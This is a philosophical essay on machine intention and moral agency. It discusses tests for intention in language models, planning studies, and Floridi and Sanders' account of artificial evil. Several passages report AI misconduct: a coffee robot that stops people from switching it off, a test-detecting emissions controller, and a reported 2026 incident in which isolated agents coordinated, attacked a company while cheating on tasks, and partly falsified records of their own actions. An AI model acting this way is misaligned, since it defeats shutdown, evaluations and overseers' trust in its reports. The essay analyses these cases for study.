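Suppose a route-planning program has to choose between a village road and a bypass for a night delivery. It scores 10 points if the parcel arrives by six in the morning, and loses 2 if the lorry has to pay a toll and 1 if it wakes the villagers. The village road gets the parcel there in time but has a toll, and the lorry will wake people up, so it scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. The bypass is free and quiet but too slow to arrive by six, so it scores 0. The program chooses the village road.

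| What we guarantee | Score for the bypass | At least 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The parcel arrives in time | 10 | Yes |
| The villagers wake up | −1 | No |
| Both | 9 | Yes |

If the parcel were going to arrive in time anyway, the bypass would be better than the village road, so the program intends the parcel to arrive in time. If the villagers were going to wake up anyway, the village road would still be better, so the program does not intend to wake them, although its calculation includes their waking. The bypass would also be better if both results were guaranteed, but the third condition rules this pair out because guaranteeing the parcel's arrival is enough by itself.

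Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the example of a murderer called Louis to show that *Y* sometimes has to be larger than *O*. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 points to him, so he scores 100 if he is not caught. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would score only 50 by staying at home, so he would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true. Neither death therefore looks intended when tested on its own. Staying at home is as good as planting the bomb only if both deaths are guaranteed, so he intends both.

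The definition also covers the means to a goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. It must get the beans, work the coffee machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could skip any of them if somebody else guaranteed the result.

Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which variables we use to describe the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop, where hitting a man will stop it. If the causal model has one variable for hitting him and another for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends only the hit. If a single variable covers both, the same person intends to kill him. We can look up the route planner's variables because its programmers chose them, but nobody knows what the right variables are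 for a large language model.

More seriously, the definition takes the agent's utility for granted. We can use it to identify which results the route planner intends, if the planner intends anything, but a haulage firm set the planner's utility by choosing the points. Johnson could accept every line of the table and still say that it describes what the firm wants.

### Testing for intention by behaviour

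For systems whose utility nobody knows, Ward and colleagues have a second version of the definition that uses behaviour alone. If Γ(*M*) is what a system does in situation *M*, the system intends the outcomes *Y* when

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* guaranteed)

and no smaller set of outcomes would change its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always does what is best for it, however the situation changes, and that changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

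They apply the test to a program that had learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the player, the program ignored it and ran on to the end. So getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running to the right. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

They also tried GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help. In another exchange, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped the subject once the user said the word, but kept trying if he said "apple".

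These are single demonstrations, and a change of wording can change a language model's output for many reasons. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have identified the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it may have led GPT-4 to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness.

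The test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat turns the heating off if somebody lights a fire, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. That is sensible, but it makes intention a matter of degree, with no obvious point at which Johnson would have to accept that a computer has intentions of its own.

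### Choosing the rhyme in advance

Plans settle things in advance, and behaviour can't easily show whether a system has done this. Researchers have therefore looked inside language models while they write rhyming couplets. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It might pick the rhyming word only at the end of the line, or it might have one ready from the start and write towards it.

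*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had the model Claude 3.5 Haiku write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Before the model wrote the line, patterns of activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were already present. Without intervention, the model ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it ended the line with "a powerful habit".

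This is good evidence that something in the model fixed the ending in advance. For this to count as a plan, though, the ending should also shape the words that lead up to it, as when a model writes "an" because the answer to come begins with a vowel. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls the first stage forward planning and the second backward planning. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

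*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the Qwen-3 models, with less impressive results. The experimenters multiplied the activity for a couplet's own rhyme by −3 and the activity for a different rhyme by 7. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme and the words before it, but those words did not necessarily suit the new rhyme any better. A poet who had decided to end on "habit" would usually try to make the earlier words fit it.

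Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish what a model's internal activity contains from what the model uses. They gave models from three families a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 couplets to guess the coming rhyme word from the activity at the line break, and tested it on 200. In the largest model of each family, the classifier guessed clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the next line. Among the Gemma-3 models, this advantage grew from 0.11 for the smallest to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

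They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, up to 63% of the continuations switched to the other rhyme (95% interval 48 to 78%, from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each). In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, almost none did. The rhyme was readable at the line break in those models too, but it hardly affected the continuations there, which continued to depend on the last word of the first line.

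Ma and Rui's experiment suggests that much of the evidence for planning in language models could show only that a model has information about what it will write later, not that it uses that information to write. Gemma is an exception, since a state formed in advance does guide what it writes. But this is a small part of what Bratman meant by a plan, because the rhyme word comes only about eight tokens later and there is no sign in the experiment that the model would keep to the rhyme if something else came up.

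### Keeping a goal

Intentions usually persist over time. A woman who intends to travel on Thursday doesn't forget her plan when someone mentions Friday. Two studies from 2026 test whether language models are similarly steady when they act as agents, taking a series of steps towards a goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put an agent in simple grid worlds and compared its path with the best possible one. Changing the layout without making it harder did not affect the agent, which could also reach one thing in order to get to another. Harder grids and irrelevant objects that looked like goals did affect it. The experimenters warn that a failure may show only that an agent cannot reach a goal. Success is also inconclusive, because an agent that has only learned to find short paths will look goal-directed in a grid.

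In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to the goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the text they were working from contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted away from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct themselves.

One explanation is that these agents never had a goal of their own and just continued whatever pattern they found in the text. A kinder one is that they had a goal and lost it, as a new employee might after reading a predecessor's muddled notes. Their steadiness under direct pressure somewhat supports the kinder explanation. But an employee told to maximise profits would normally notice at some point that she was no longer doing it. If she never did, we might wonder whether she had taken in the instruction at all.

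### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Johnson's first condition requires beliefs and desires as well as an intention. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions. The dispute also matters to engineers, because lying and deception are usually defined in terms of these states.

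In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) carried out the most thorough test so far of the part about belief. They reasoned that if a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about her. They tested models in three areas: kidney disease, a party game in which players look for a hidden werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. In each area, they asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test or take a bet.

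Smolin and Wilder estimated the number from a model's answers to one kind of question and used it to predict its answers to the other. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 at ranking the answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation. The predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder moved to a new area or reworded the decisions. Less capable models did much worse and were more likely to give inconsistent answers, such as putting a chance at 60% and then refusing a bet at generous odds.

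This is strong evidence that the best models are consistent, which sceptics had doubted. On Dennett's view, it comes close to showing that they have beliefs, at least about questions like these, but on Searle's view it shows very little. A hospital's risk calculator also produces one number that could settle every decision about a patient, and few people think the calculator believes the patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical dispute open. They found that a model's estimated belief could change during reasoning, so it may be better to ascribe a belief to one run of a model than to the model as a whole.

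Their study does not cover desires, but *AI Wellbeing* (2025) does. It discusses a language agent (a program built around a language model) that has many conversations in a day, which gradually lead to a party. The paper argues that little connects these conversations unless we suppose that the agent wants to hold a party. On theories that define desire by how a being is disposed to behave, this is a good case for saying that the agent has that desire.

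The sceptic can answer that a goal easily connects the conversations if someone has written it into the text that the program keeps consulting. The desire would then be like a diary entry. But a forgetful man who relies on a diary still wants to go to the parties he has written down. Unlike the program, he had some reason to write the entry.

### Whose intentions would they be?

If engineers built a machine with a lasting aim that shaped its steps, someone could still object that the aim was not the machine's own, because the engineers put it there. Powers considers a version of this objection, that a computer's states are "merely a function of its program". He answers it with his distinction between internal and external states, so his answer is only as strong as his case for internal states.

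List has a better reply, which returns to the comparison with parents. We do not normally hold parents responsible for what their child does as an adult. If outside causes prevented an intention from being one's own, nobody would have intentions of their own. Dennett went further and claimed that natural selection designed our minds, so human intentionality is derived too. List adds that some programs might evolve in an artificial environment without a human designer. Even in an ordinary language model like Gemma, where engineers choose the training method and data, nobody programmed in the rhyme at the line break.

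An engineer is more like a hypnotist than a parent, since engineers have more control over a machine than parents have over a child. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman intend to post a letter at noon. She looks for her coat, checks the clock and crosses the road to the postbox. It would be odd to deny that she intends to post the letter, since that intention explains why she crossed the road. We doubt whether she should answer for it. The objection from design is therefore a reason to hesitate before holding a machine responsible, but not a reason to deny that it has intentions. The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä, whom List names as opponents, refuse to hold machines responsible.

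Unlike the hypnotised woman, an ordinary adult can weigh an aim against other things she cares about and give it up. A student who went to medical school because her parents expected it may realise in her second year that she hates it, and leave. A machine's intentions would be its own in this sense only if something in the machine gave it grounds for rejecting an aim its makers had chosen. Some of the trading agents did abandon their original goal, but only after taking in the record of an agent that had already drifted, which is different from reconsidering the goal and rejecting it.

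## Does calling a computer moral explain what it does?

Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent does not require intentions, so a computer could meet it without having any of its own. Fritz and colleagues ask what anyone gains by calling a program moral on this definition. Their objection applies even if the definition is coherent and some existing programs satisfy it.

### The redundancy objection

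Fritz and colleagues were answering a claim about description as well as one about ethics. They say that philosophers and sociologists of technology increasingly call AI systems agents or moral agents, on the ground that we cannot otherwise understand what a machine contributes when it and a human being produce something together. Fritz and colleagues think we understand this better if we use those words only for human beings. Against Floridi in particular, they argue roughly as follows:

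1. Floridi and Sanders call a program moral because of its effects on others, not because of anything in its mind.
2. Many other things help or harm people, and nobody calls them moral for it.
3. So calling a program moral is worthwhile only if it tells us more about how the program produces its effects, or helps us decide who is responsible for them.
4. It tells us nothing more about how the program produces its effects.
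5. It does not help us decide who is responsible, since Floridi and Sanders's moral agents need not be responsible for anything.
6. So calling a program moral is redundant.

The examples for the second step are an illness, an avalanche, a chainsaw, a rabid dog and a roof tile. The fourth step is about description and the fifth about responsibility. Someone who wants to keep the word "moral" needs only one of these two steps to be false, so even if the fourth were fully established, the fifth would still need to be settled.

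Two of the four, Fritz and Brandt, had made the case in German a year earlier in *Verteilte Moral in Zeiten von KI?* (2019, roughly "Distributed morality in the age of AI?"). They argue that Floridi can only mean "concerning morality" when he calls a program moral, since he has set its mental states aside. In that sense, they say, a flood is a moral phenomenon too, because it makes people suffer. They call Floridi's point "banal and redundant" because everybody already knew that harm need not come from human beings. If the new idea is that the program is an *agent*, they ask what that adds, since people could correct a harmful program without calling it one.

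No one seems to have published a reply to this objection, although Floridi and Sanders anticipated part of it. The fourth step is easier to test if we separate calling a program moral from calling it a cause or an agent.

### Cause, agent and moral

Saying that the recruitment program *caused* a low score means that the score would have been different without the program. This claim is more useful with some detail. In the imaginary version of the program, the word "women's" lowers a CV's score by one star. Anyone who knows this can predict that a CV that gets two stars with the word would get three without it, and an engineer can raise the score by setting the word's weight to zero.

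Calling the program an *agent*, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, adds that it is adaptive, which allows a prediction that a list of its present weights does not. If the company sets the weight to zero but the program keeps learning from the same hiring decisions, it may start to mark down the names of women's colleges instead. The repair would last if the program had stopped learning. So anyone who knows that the program is adaptive has a reason to change the decisions it learns from and to keep checking the scores after the repair.

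Calling the program *moral* adds that its actions can be good or bad for somebody. Suppose the company runs two copies of the program, which learn from the same hiring decisions and rate the same CVs. The company sends one copy's ratings to the recruiters and deletes the other's unread. Only the first copy can keep a woman from getting an interview, so it seems that only the first is a moral agent. Yet both copies give her two stars, would give her three if her CV lacked the word, and will learn the same things next month. If you know how one of them works, you learn nothing about its ratings from being told that it is the moral one.

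A defender could answer that the second copy is also a moral agent because it is *capable* of doing harm, since somebody could start sending its ratings to the recruiters. But somebody could connect almost any program to something that matters. On this reading nearly every agent is a moral agent, and calling an agent moral explains even less.

The word "moral" does give a little causal information. If the first copy is moral and the second is not, the first copy's ratings must reach somebody who can be harmed. But "recruiters read these ratings" gives the same information more exactly, and the company can see from it what to change.

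"Evil", as Floridi and Sanders define it, is somewhat more informative. In the earlier example, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's was 0.6, but the company required at least 0.8. Someone who knew the requirement and heard only that the program was evil could work out that the ratio was below 0.8, and might expect a similar result from the next batch of CVs. If the company then lowered its requirement to 0.5, the program would become good while still shortlisting the same people. The forecast therefore depends on the ratio, and we could make it just as well without the word "evil".

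### A control unit that detected the test

Fritz and Brandt apply Floridi's vocabulary to the Volkswagen diesel scandal. A control unit in the cars used sensor data, such as wheel movement and engine temperature, to detect when a car was in a standard emissions test. During the test, it made the exhaust-cleaning system work well enough for the car to pass. Afterwards, it switched the system off or made it less effective.

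They conclude that the unit was not a moral agent by Floridi's criteria. It responded to its inputs, but it did too little without them to count as autonomous, and it was not adaptive. A unit that used machine learning to find its own way of passing the test would have qualified. But they think calling even that unit a moral agent would not help anyone understand how the people and devices involved worked together.

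However, the comparison between the two units partly counts against them. An inspector who suspects the actual unit can look for the routine that detects the test and have somebody remove it. The learning unit may have no such routine, or at least none that anybody wrote. The inspector would do better to measure its exhaust on ordinary roads, and the makers would have to change what the unit learns to achieve. Floridi's criteria therefore mark a difference that matters to anyone who wants to stop the cheating. But the difference comes from adaptability, not morality, because both units pollute the same air.

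Fritz and Brandt seem to want a richer description of learning machines than "cause". Johnson, in later work with Mario Verdicchio, calls a machine's contribution *causal agency*, as opposed to the intentional agency of people. Fritz and Brandt complain that this describes machines only negatively, and would like a positive account of how self-learning algorithms behave. They also accept a point from Peter-Paul Verbeek, the third theorist they discuss, that people may overlook a device altogether if it falls below a certain threshold of attention. So their objection to calling machines agents is not that the machines are too simple to be worth describing.

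### Evaluating without explaining

A defender of Floridi and Sanders might say that "moral" isn't meant to describe causes. When an accountant calls a payment illegal, she describes how it stands in relation to the law, not how the money moved, yet nobody concludes that the word is redundant. Perhaps "moral" similarly describes how a program stands in relation to our values.

This reply targets the third step of the objection, which allows a word only two uses, describing causes and deciding who is responsible. A word can also be used to evaluate something. Floridi and Sanders made much the same point in 2004, when they said their critics wrongly assumed that ethics is only about responsibility. Floridi also had a practical purpose. According to *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, mind-less morality lets us bypass questions about machines' mental states and tackle "vital issues" where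 artificial agents are part of everyday life.

Fritz and Brandt agree that ethics is about more than responsibility, but they cannot see what the phrase "moral agent" is for. They point out that a machine can be a subject for ethics without anybody calling it moral or an agent. They wonder whether Floridi thinks ethicists will take an interest in a machine only if someone calls it a moral agent.

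The defender's reply is less convincing because "moral agent", unlike "illegal", is not an evaluation. A fair recruitment program and an unfair one are both moral agents in Floridi and Sanders's sense. "Moral" here is the opposite of "non-moral", not of "immoral", so calling a program a moral agent means only that it is appropriate to evaluate it morally. Saying that its ratings are unfair is such an evaluation, and one can say this without having called the program a moral agent.

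Evaluations can also help with explanation by affecting which facts people try to explain. A program's scores will differ in many ways, for instance between long CVs and short ones, or between applicants whose names begin with A and those whose names begin with B. An engineer who thinks a gap between men and women would be unfair has a reason to look for one and find its cause. She still has to examine the program to learn that the word "women's" is part of that cause.

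### Would people fail the same test?

If "moral" adds nothing to a causal description of a program, perhaps it adds nothing to a causal description of a person either. We might explain everything a woman did by her beliefs, desires and circumstances, without needing to mention that she was good. This would be awkward for Fritz and colleagues, who want to go on calling people moral agents.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed about whether moral facts explain anything. Their debate was about whether we have reason to believe in moral facts. It was not about computers, and Fritz and colleagues cite neither philosopher. The connection to the redundancy objection is inferred here from the similarity of the arguments.

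*Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, by Cline, describes two observations that Harman compared. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and at once believes that a proton has gone by. Jane sees Albert set fire to a cat and at once believes that he is doing wrong. We need to suppose that there was a proton to explain the physicist's belief. But Harman thought we could explain Jane's belief with just her moral outlook and her beliefs about what Albert was doing, without supposing that burning cats really is wrong.

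Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things, both what people do and what others think of them. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, he concluded that there must be moral facts, because facts that don't exist can't explain anything. His best-known example is Hitler's moral depravity. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give the test he used. If a fact is irrelevant to explaining something, then taking the fact away should leave that thing unchanged and no harder to explain. By this test Hitler's depravity is relevant, because he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been depraved.

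There are two ways to imagine that Hitler was not depraved. One is to imagine a better man, who would not have done what Hitler did. The other is to keep everything he did the same and imagine that we are so mistaken about morality that such deeds are not depraved. In the second case we would still believe that he was depraved, so his depravity looks irrelevant to why we believe it.

But as *Summary: Sturgeon – the Necessity of Moral Facts* explains, Sturgeon thought physics faced the same problem. If the physicist's theories were wildly mistaken and vapour trails did not indicate protons, she would still believe a proton had gone by. Moral facts and protons both pass the test, but only if we keep our background theories fixed.

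This seems a good answer to the charge that moral facts are in a worse position than protons, but Sturgeon's test is lenient. If a falling roof tile had not been bad for anyone, it would not have broken the postman's arm. By the test, the badness of the fall is therefore relevant to the broken arm, even though the tile's weight and speed are enough to explain the injury. Whether moral properties explain anything remains an open question even for people. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, surveys the test's limitations but still argues that moral properties are indispensable to explanation. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, objects that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of the world.

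Suppose Sturgeon is right. His success would not help Floridi and Sanders, because "depraved" and "moral" differ in a way that the two copies of the recruitment program bring out. We cannot imagine Hitler without his depravity unless we change his character, and a man with a different character would have acted differently. To make the first copy of the program non-moral, we need only stop the recruiters from reading its ratings, and it will give the woman two stars as before. Her score fails even Sturgeon's lenient test. (Her missed interview passes it, but only because nobody would have turned her down over a rating that nobody read.)

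"Depraved" is also much more informative than "moral". Philosophers call words like "depraved", "honest" and "cruel" *thick*, because they describe as well as evaluate, and words like "good" and "wrong" *thin*. If you know that a man is honest, you can predict that he will hand in a wallet he finds and own up to a mistake in his expenses. Knowing only that he is a moral agent doesn't let you predict either. A moral agent can be good or bad, so the term is a poor candidate for explaining what anyone does, human or not.

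In the recruitment case, moral explanation is more promising as an account of why Amazon abandoned the program. *Moral Explanations* gives the example of a historian who claims that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end. One could likewise say that the unfairness of Amazon's program contributed to its end, since Amazon disbanded the team partly because of the bias. Harman could reply that Amazon's *belief* that the program was biased is enough to explain this. Either way, the explanation covers why people abandoned the program, not why it gave the scores it did.

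Fritz and colleagues should therefore not argue that we ought to drop every moral word that fails to describe causes, since we learn little about causes even when we call a person a "moral agent". Their argument doesn't require this, because it also allows us to keep a word that helps us decide who is responsible. "Moral agent" does this for people by picking out those we can sensibly blame.

### When less detail explains more

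The word "agent" needs a separate test because Fritz and colleagues also object to it, and calling the recruitment program an agent did allow a new prediction about it. Someone might still think that a complete list of the program's weights and training steps would make the word unnecessary.

Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a similar argument about morality, the *exclusion argument*. In its example, Charles believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard. If her keeping her word explains his belief, there seems to be nothing left for her goodness to explain. The same reasoning applies to every moral belief, so moral facts are irrelevant.

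If this argument worked in general, it would exclude far more than morality. Suppose a lift can carry 600 kilograms. Eight people weighing 640 kilograms in total get in, and it doesn't move. We could explain this by listing what each of them weighs, but that wouldn't make the total irrelevant. If one passenger changed places with somebody outside who weighed the same, the list would be different but the lift still wouldn't move. If a man of 70 kilograms got out, the load would fall to 570 kilograms and the lift would go up. Changes to the list affect whether the lift moves only if they change the total, so many of the differences it records don't matter.

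This way of comparing explanations comes from *interventionist* accounts, developed mainly by the philosopher James Woodward. On these accounts, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first while leaving other relevant things alone. A good causal explanation shows which interventions would make a difference. A higher-level description, one that leaves out detail, gives better causal information when it groups together the detailed states that lead to the same result and separates those that lead to different ones. The total load does this. "There are eight people in the lift" also leaves out detail, but it is a worse explanation than the list, because eight small children could have gone up without trouble.

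Some philosophers call an explanation like the one that cites total load a *program* explanation (the term is unrelated to software), and one that traces the underlying causes a *process* explanation. Field (2010) argues that someone with unlimited knowledge of the lower-level facts would already know what determines whether the result would have been different. That may be right, but no engineer has unlimited knowledge of a large neural network. Even someone who did would presumably notice that it doesn't matter which passenger gets out, as long as the load falls below the limit.

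Which level is better also depends on what we are trying to explain. If a woman asks why her CV got two stars, "the word 'women's' has a weight of −1" is an excellent answer. If the company asks why the program keeps finding new ways to mark women down, that answer is too detailed. The program could have learned thousands of different sets of weights from the same hiring decisions, and many of them would have caused the same problem. The explanation "it learns to copy our past decisions" covers them all, and the company can see from it that it needs to change the decisions it gives the program.

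So describing the program as learning can improve on describing its weights, and to that extent Floridi and Sanders are right to value more abstract descriptions. But the useful information in "agent" here is that the program learns. Someone who hears the word may take it in a stronger sense, to mean that the program has an aim and will look for another way to achieve it if the first is blocked. In that sense, "agent" would be worse than redundant, because it would lead to bad predictions. If the recruiters stop reading the ratings, the program will not try to win back their attention.

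### Agents with a mistaken belief

For some newer systems, the stronger sense of "agent" gives much better predictions. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, another research group.

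Wijk and colleagues explain the attack by what the agents wanted and believed. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that could not be done as intended, and these agents looked for ways to cheat. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers and would disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they had.

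Explaining the agents' behaviour by their aims and beliefs gives far less detail than a record of every calculation in 700 runs, but the record alone would not show anyone what to change. The explanation suggests that fewer agents might have looked for a way to cheat if the tasks had been possible, and that they would have had much less reason to investigate the scorer if they had known there was no second check. It also separates two motives, since an agent that only wanted the right answers would have stopped once it had them.

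The explanation could still be wrong. Wijk and colleagues relied largely on the agents' messages and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. This was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning also doesn't always reveal what caused its behaviour. A better test would be to run the same agents again, tell some of them the truth about the scorer, and see whether those agents behave differently.

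We can use the explanation without settling whether these were real beliefs. Dennett and Searle would disagree about that, but both could accept that something in the agents represented a check that did not exist, and that correcting that representation would probably have changed what the agents did. The redundancy objection is therefore much weaker against "agent" than against "moral", at least for systems like these. Fritz and colleagues could accept the explanation but ask for another word, since "agent" already has a stricter meaning in philosophy. Any replacement would still have to mean that the system pursues an aim and changes its methods when they fail.

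Calling these agents *moral* agents would not improve the explanation, because it would suggest no further change that OpenAI could have made. A thick word such as "deceptive", which both describes and criticizes, might be more useful. The agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, they had succeeded in places, though only on a small scale. Calling them "deceptive" would warn investigators not to take those records at face value. Saying that the agents tried to make their records misleading would give the same warning without the moral criticism.

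## How does a harmful computer differ from an avalanche or a disease?

Nobody calls an avalanche a moral agent for burying a village, and Fritz and colleagues think there is no better reason to call a program one for the harm it does. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how the two differ. Floridi and Sanders had already compared programs with natural disasters in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), and concluded that the harm programs do belongs in a category of its own.

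### Three kinds of evil

Philosophers traditionally divide evils into two kinds. *Moral evil*, such as war or torture, comes from people who are responsible for what they do. *Natural evil*, such as an earthquake or a famine, is evil that people neither start nor can prevent or control. "Evil" is broader here than in everyday English, and its source need not be wicked. Floridi and Sanders call an action evil if it can damage something severely and unnecessarily, and they call the source of the action evil only in a derivative sense.

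Floridi and Sanders think some harms fit neither category. For example, a monitor might reboot during an operation because its software clashes with another program, putting the patient at greater risk until the monitor works again. They say that people who call this bad luck or a technical incident are only admitting ignorance. They add a third category, *artificial evil*, and define it by sorting agents in two ways.

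They use "agent" very loosely in this paper, for anything that starts a change or has an effect on something else, so even an earthquake is an agent. An agent is *artificial* if it depends on people at least for coming into existence. It is *autonomous* if it has some control over what it does and pursues its own goals without anyone else's direct intervention. These are their examples:

| | Natural | Artificial |
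|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | A person, an animal, an angel, an extraterrestrial | A web robot, an expert system, a software virus |
| Not autonomous | A flood, an earthquake, nuclear fission | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Artificial evil is any evil that comes from an artificial agent. Moral evil comes from natural, autonomous agents that are responsible for what they do. All other evil from natural agents is natural evil, so a bite from a rabid dog is in the same category as an earthquake.

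The programs in Floridi and Sanders's table are both artificial and autonomous. Nothing on Fritz and colleagues' list of harmful things, which includes a chainsaw and a rabid dog, is both. A defender of Floridi and Sanders could say that the list leaves out the only combination that matters. But a chainsaw is artificial and a rabid dog is autonomous, and nobody calls either moral, so the defender would still have to explain why the combination makes something moral.

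The 2001 paper doesn't provide this explanation, because under its definitions a software virus does artificial evil, not moral evil. Floridi and Sanders reserved the word "moral" for evil done by responsible agents, which is close to how Fritz and colleagues use it. Floridi and Sanders didn't classify programs as moral agents until three years later, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*.

### Parents, pets and coins

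One objection is that artificial evil is just moral evil. If a program harms somebody, perhaps its makers did the harm and the program was their tool. Floridi and Sanders accept this for artificial agents that are not autonomous. They think it is reasonable to treat pollution as moral evil because it depends directly on what people do.

Floridi and Sanders reject the objection for autonomous programs, which they compare to children. Parents may deserve part of the blame for what their child does, but we do not normally treat the child's wrongs as the parents' own. A program that learns from experience, or makes some of its choices at random, likewise behaves in ways its makers did not settle in advance. Floridi and Sanders conclude that the makers are not morally accountable for this behaviour. It is not natural evil either, because people created the program.

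The comparison between programs and children works best when the children are grown up. If a man of thirty robs a bank, we don't blame his mother, because we can blame him. But Floridi and Sanders deny that programs are responsible for anything, so a program is more like a toddler. If a toddler releases a handbrake and the car rolls into a neighbour's wall, we want to know who left him alone in the car.

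The same paper compares programs to pets, which can do all sorts of harm but lack the intentionality, intelligence and freedom to be responsible for it. This comparison is better, but it supports the opposite conclusion. We expect more of a dog's owner because the dog can't be held responsible for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders also say that a person who gives someone a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions the recipient makes by tossing it. This is true of an ordinary coin. But if a hospital tossed coins to decide which patients to treat, we would blame whoever introduced the practice, even though nobody chose how any coin landed. A company that lets an unpredictable program rate job applicants is in much the same position.

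They are right that responsibility for software can be hard to trace. People can download a program with one click, without a clear point of sale or a description of what it should do, and may not notice they have done it. A program may also change after it leaves its makers. If the company that bought the recruitment program trained it on its own biased decisions, the original makers may not be to blame for the bias, but then the buyer is.

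Floridi and Sanders also argue against the philosopher John Kekes, who held that every evil action reflects badly on whoever did it. Kekes thought an action was autonomous only if the agent chose it freely, understood it and judged it better than the alternatives. Many evil actions fail this test, so he had to say that people can be responsible for actions that were not autonomous. He was prepared to stop excusing people on the principle that "ought implies can", which says that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Floridi and Sanders would rather keep the principle and accept that some evil reflects badly on nobody. That seems right, but the harm done by an earthquake also reflects badly on nobody, so the argument gives us no reason to put programs in a category of their own.

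### Made and placed on purpose

Johnson thinks a computer differs from an avalanche because people designed it and put it where it is for their own purposes. Both behave "from necessity" once they start, but somebody decided how the computer would behave, while a natural object could not have been otherwise.

In Johnson's example, soldiers lay a landmine during a battle. Years later, a child playing in the field steps on it and is killed. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, and nobody had to do anything further to make the mine explode. Johnson thinks the mine still differs from a natural hazard, such as a crevasse hidden under snow, because the designer built it to explode under anybody's weight and the soldiers chose the field. Their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off.

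Johnson says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm (malicious software) in each one. The program learns which techniques work on which machines, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. She thinks their ignorance only shows that they took a risk. This is more convincing than the comparison with parents, because not knowing what a program will do is a reason to be careful about releasing it and doesn't excuse someone who releases it anyway.

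Johnson admits that the line between natural and artificial things is blurred. A stick is natural, but it becomes a tool when a hunter throws it at an animal. Dogs are also hard to classify. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Sullins argues that we can comfortably call domesticated dogs a technology, because people have bred them for human ends. He also observes that people credit both a guide dog and its trainer for the dog's work. Johnson argues that we still need the distinction, because there would be no point in asking whether people should slow global warming if we could not separate the effects of human behaviour from everything else.

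A more serious problem is that her distinction is about people, not about the thing that does the harm. Ski resorts use explosives to set off small avalanches so that large ones do not build up. If one of these avalanches buries a skier, people will want to know who fired the charge and why the slope was open. But the snow is no different from snow that slides by itself. Johnson says that the purposes built into computers bring them "closer" to being moral agents than natural objects are. Yet a landmine is no more like a moral agent than a boulder is. It is only more closely connected to the people who built and laid it, who are moral agents.

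That connection still matters, and it is easy to find for the newest systems. Bryson's *The Limits of Artificial Agency* describes their builders watching in horror as ordinary users let these unvalidated systems control passwords and credit cards. If one of them empties a bank account, it could do so only because somebody gave it access.

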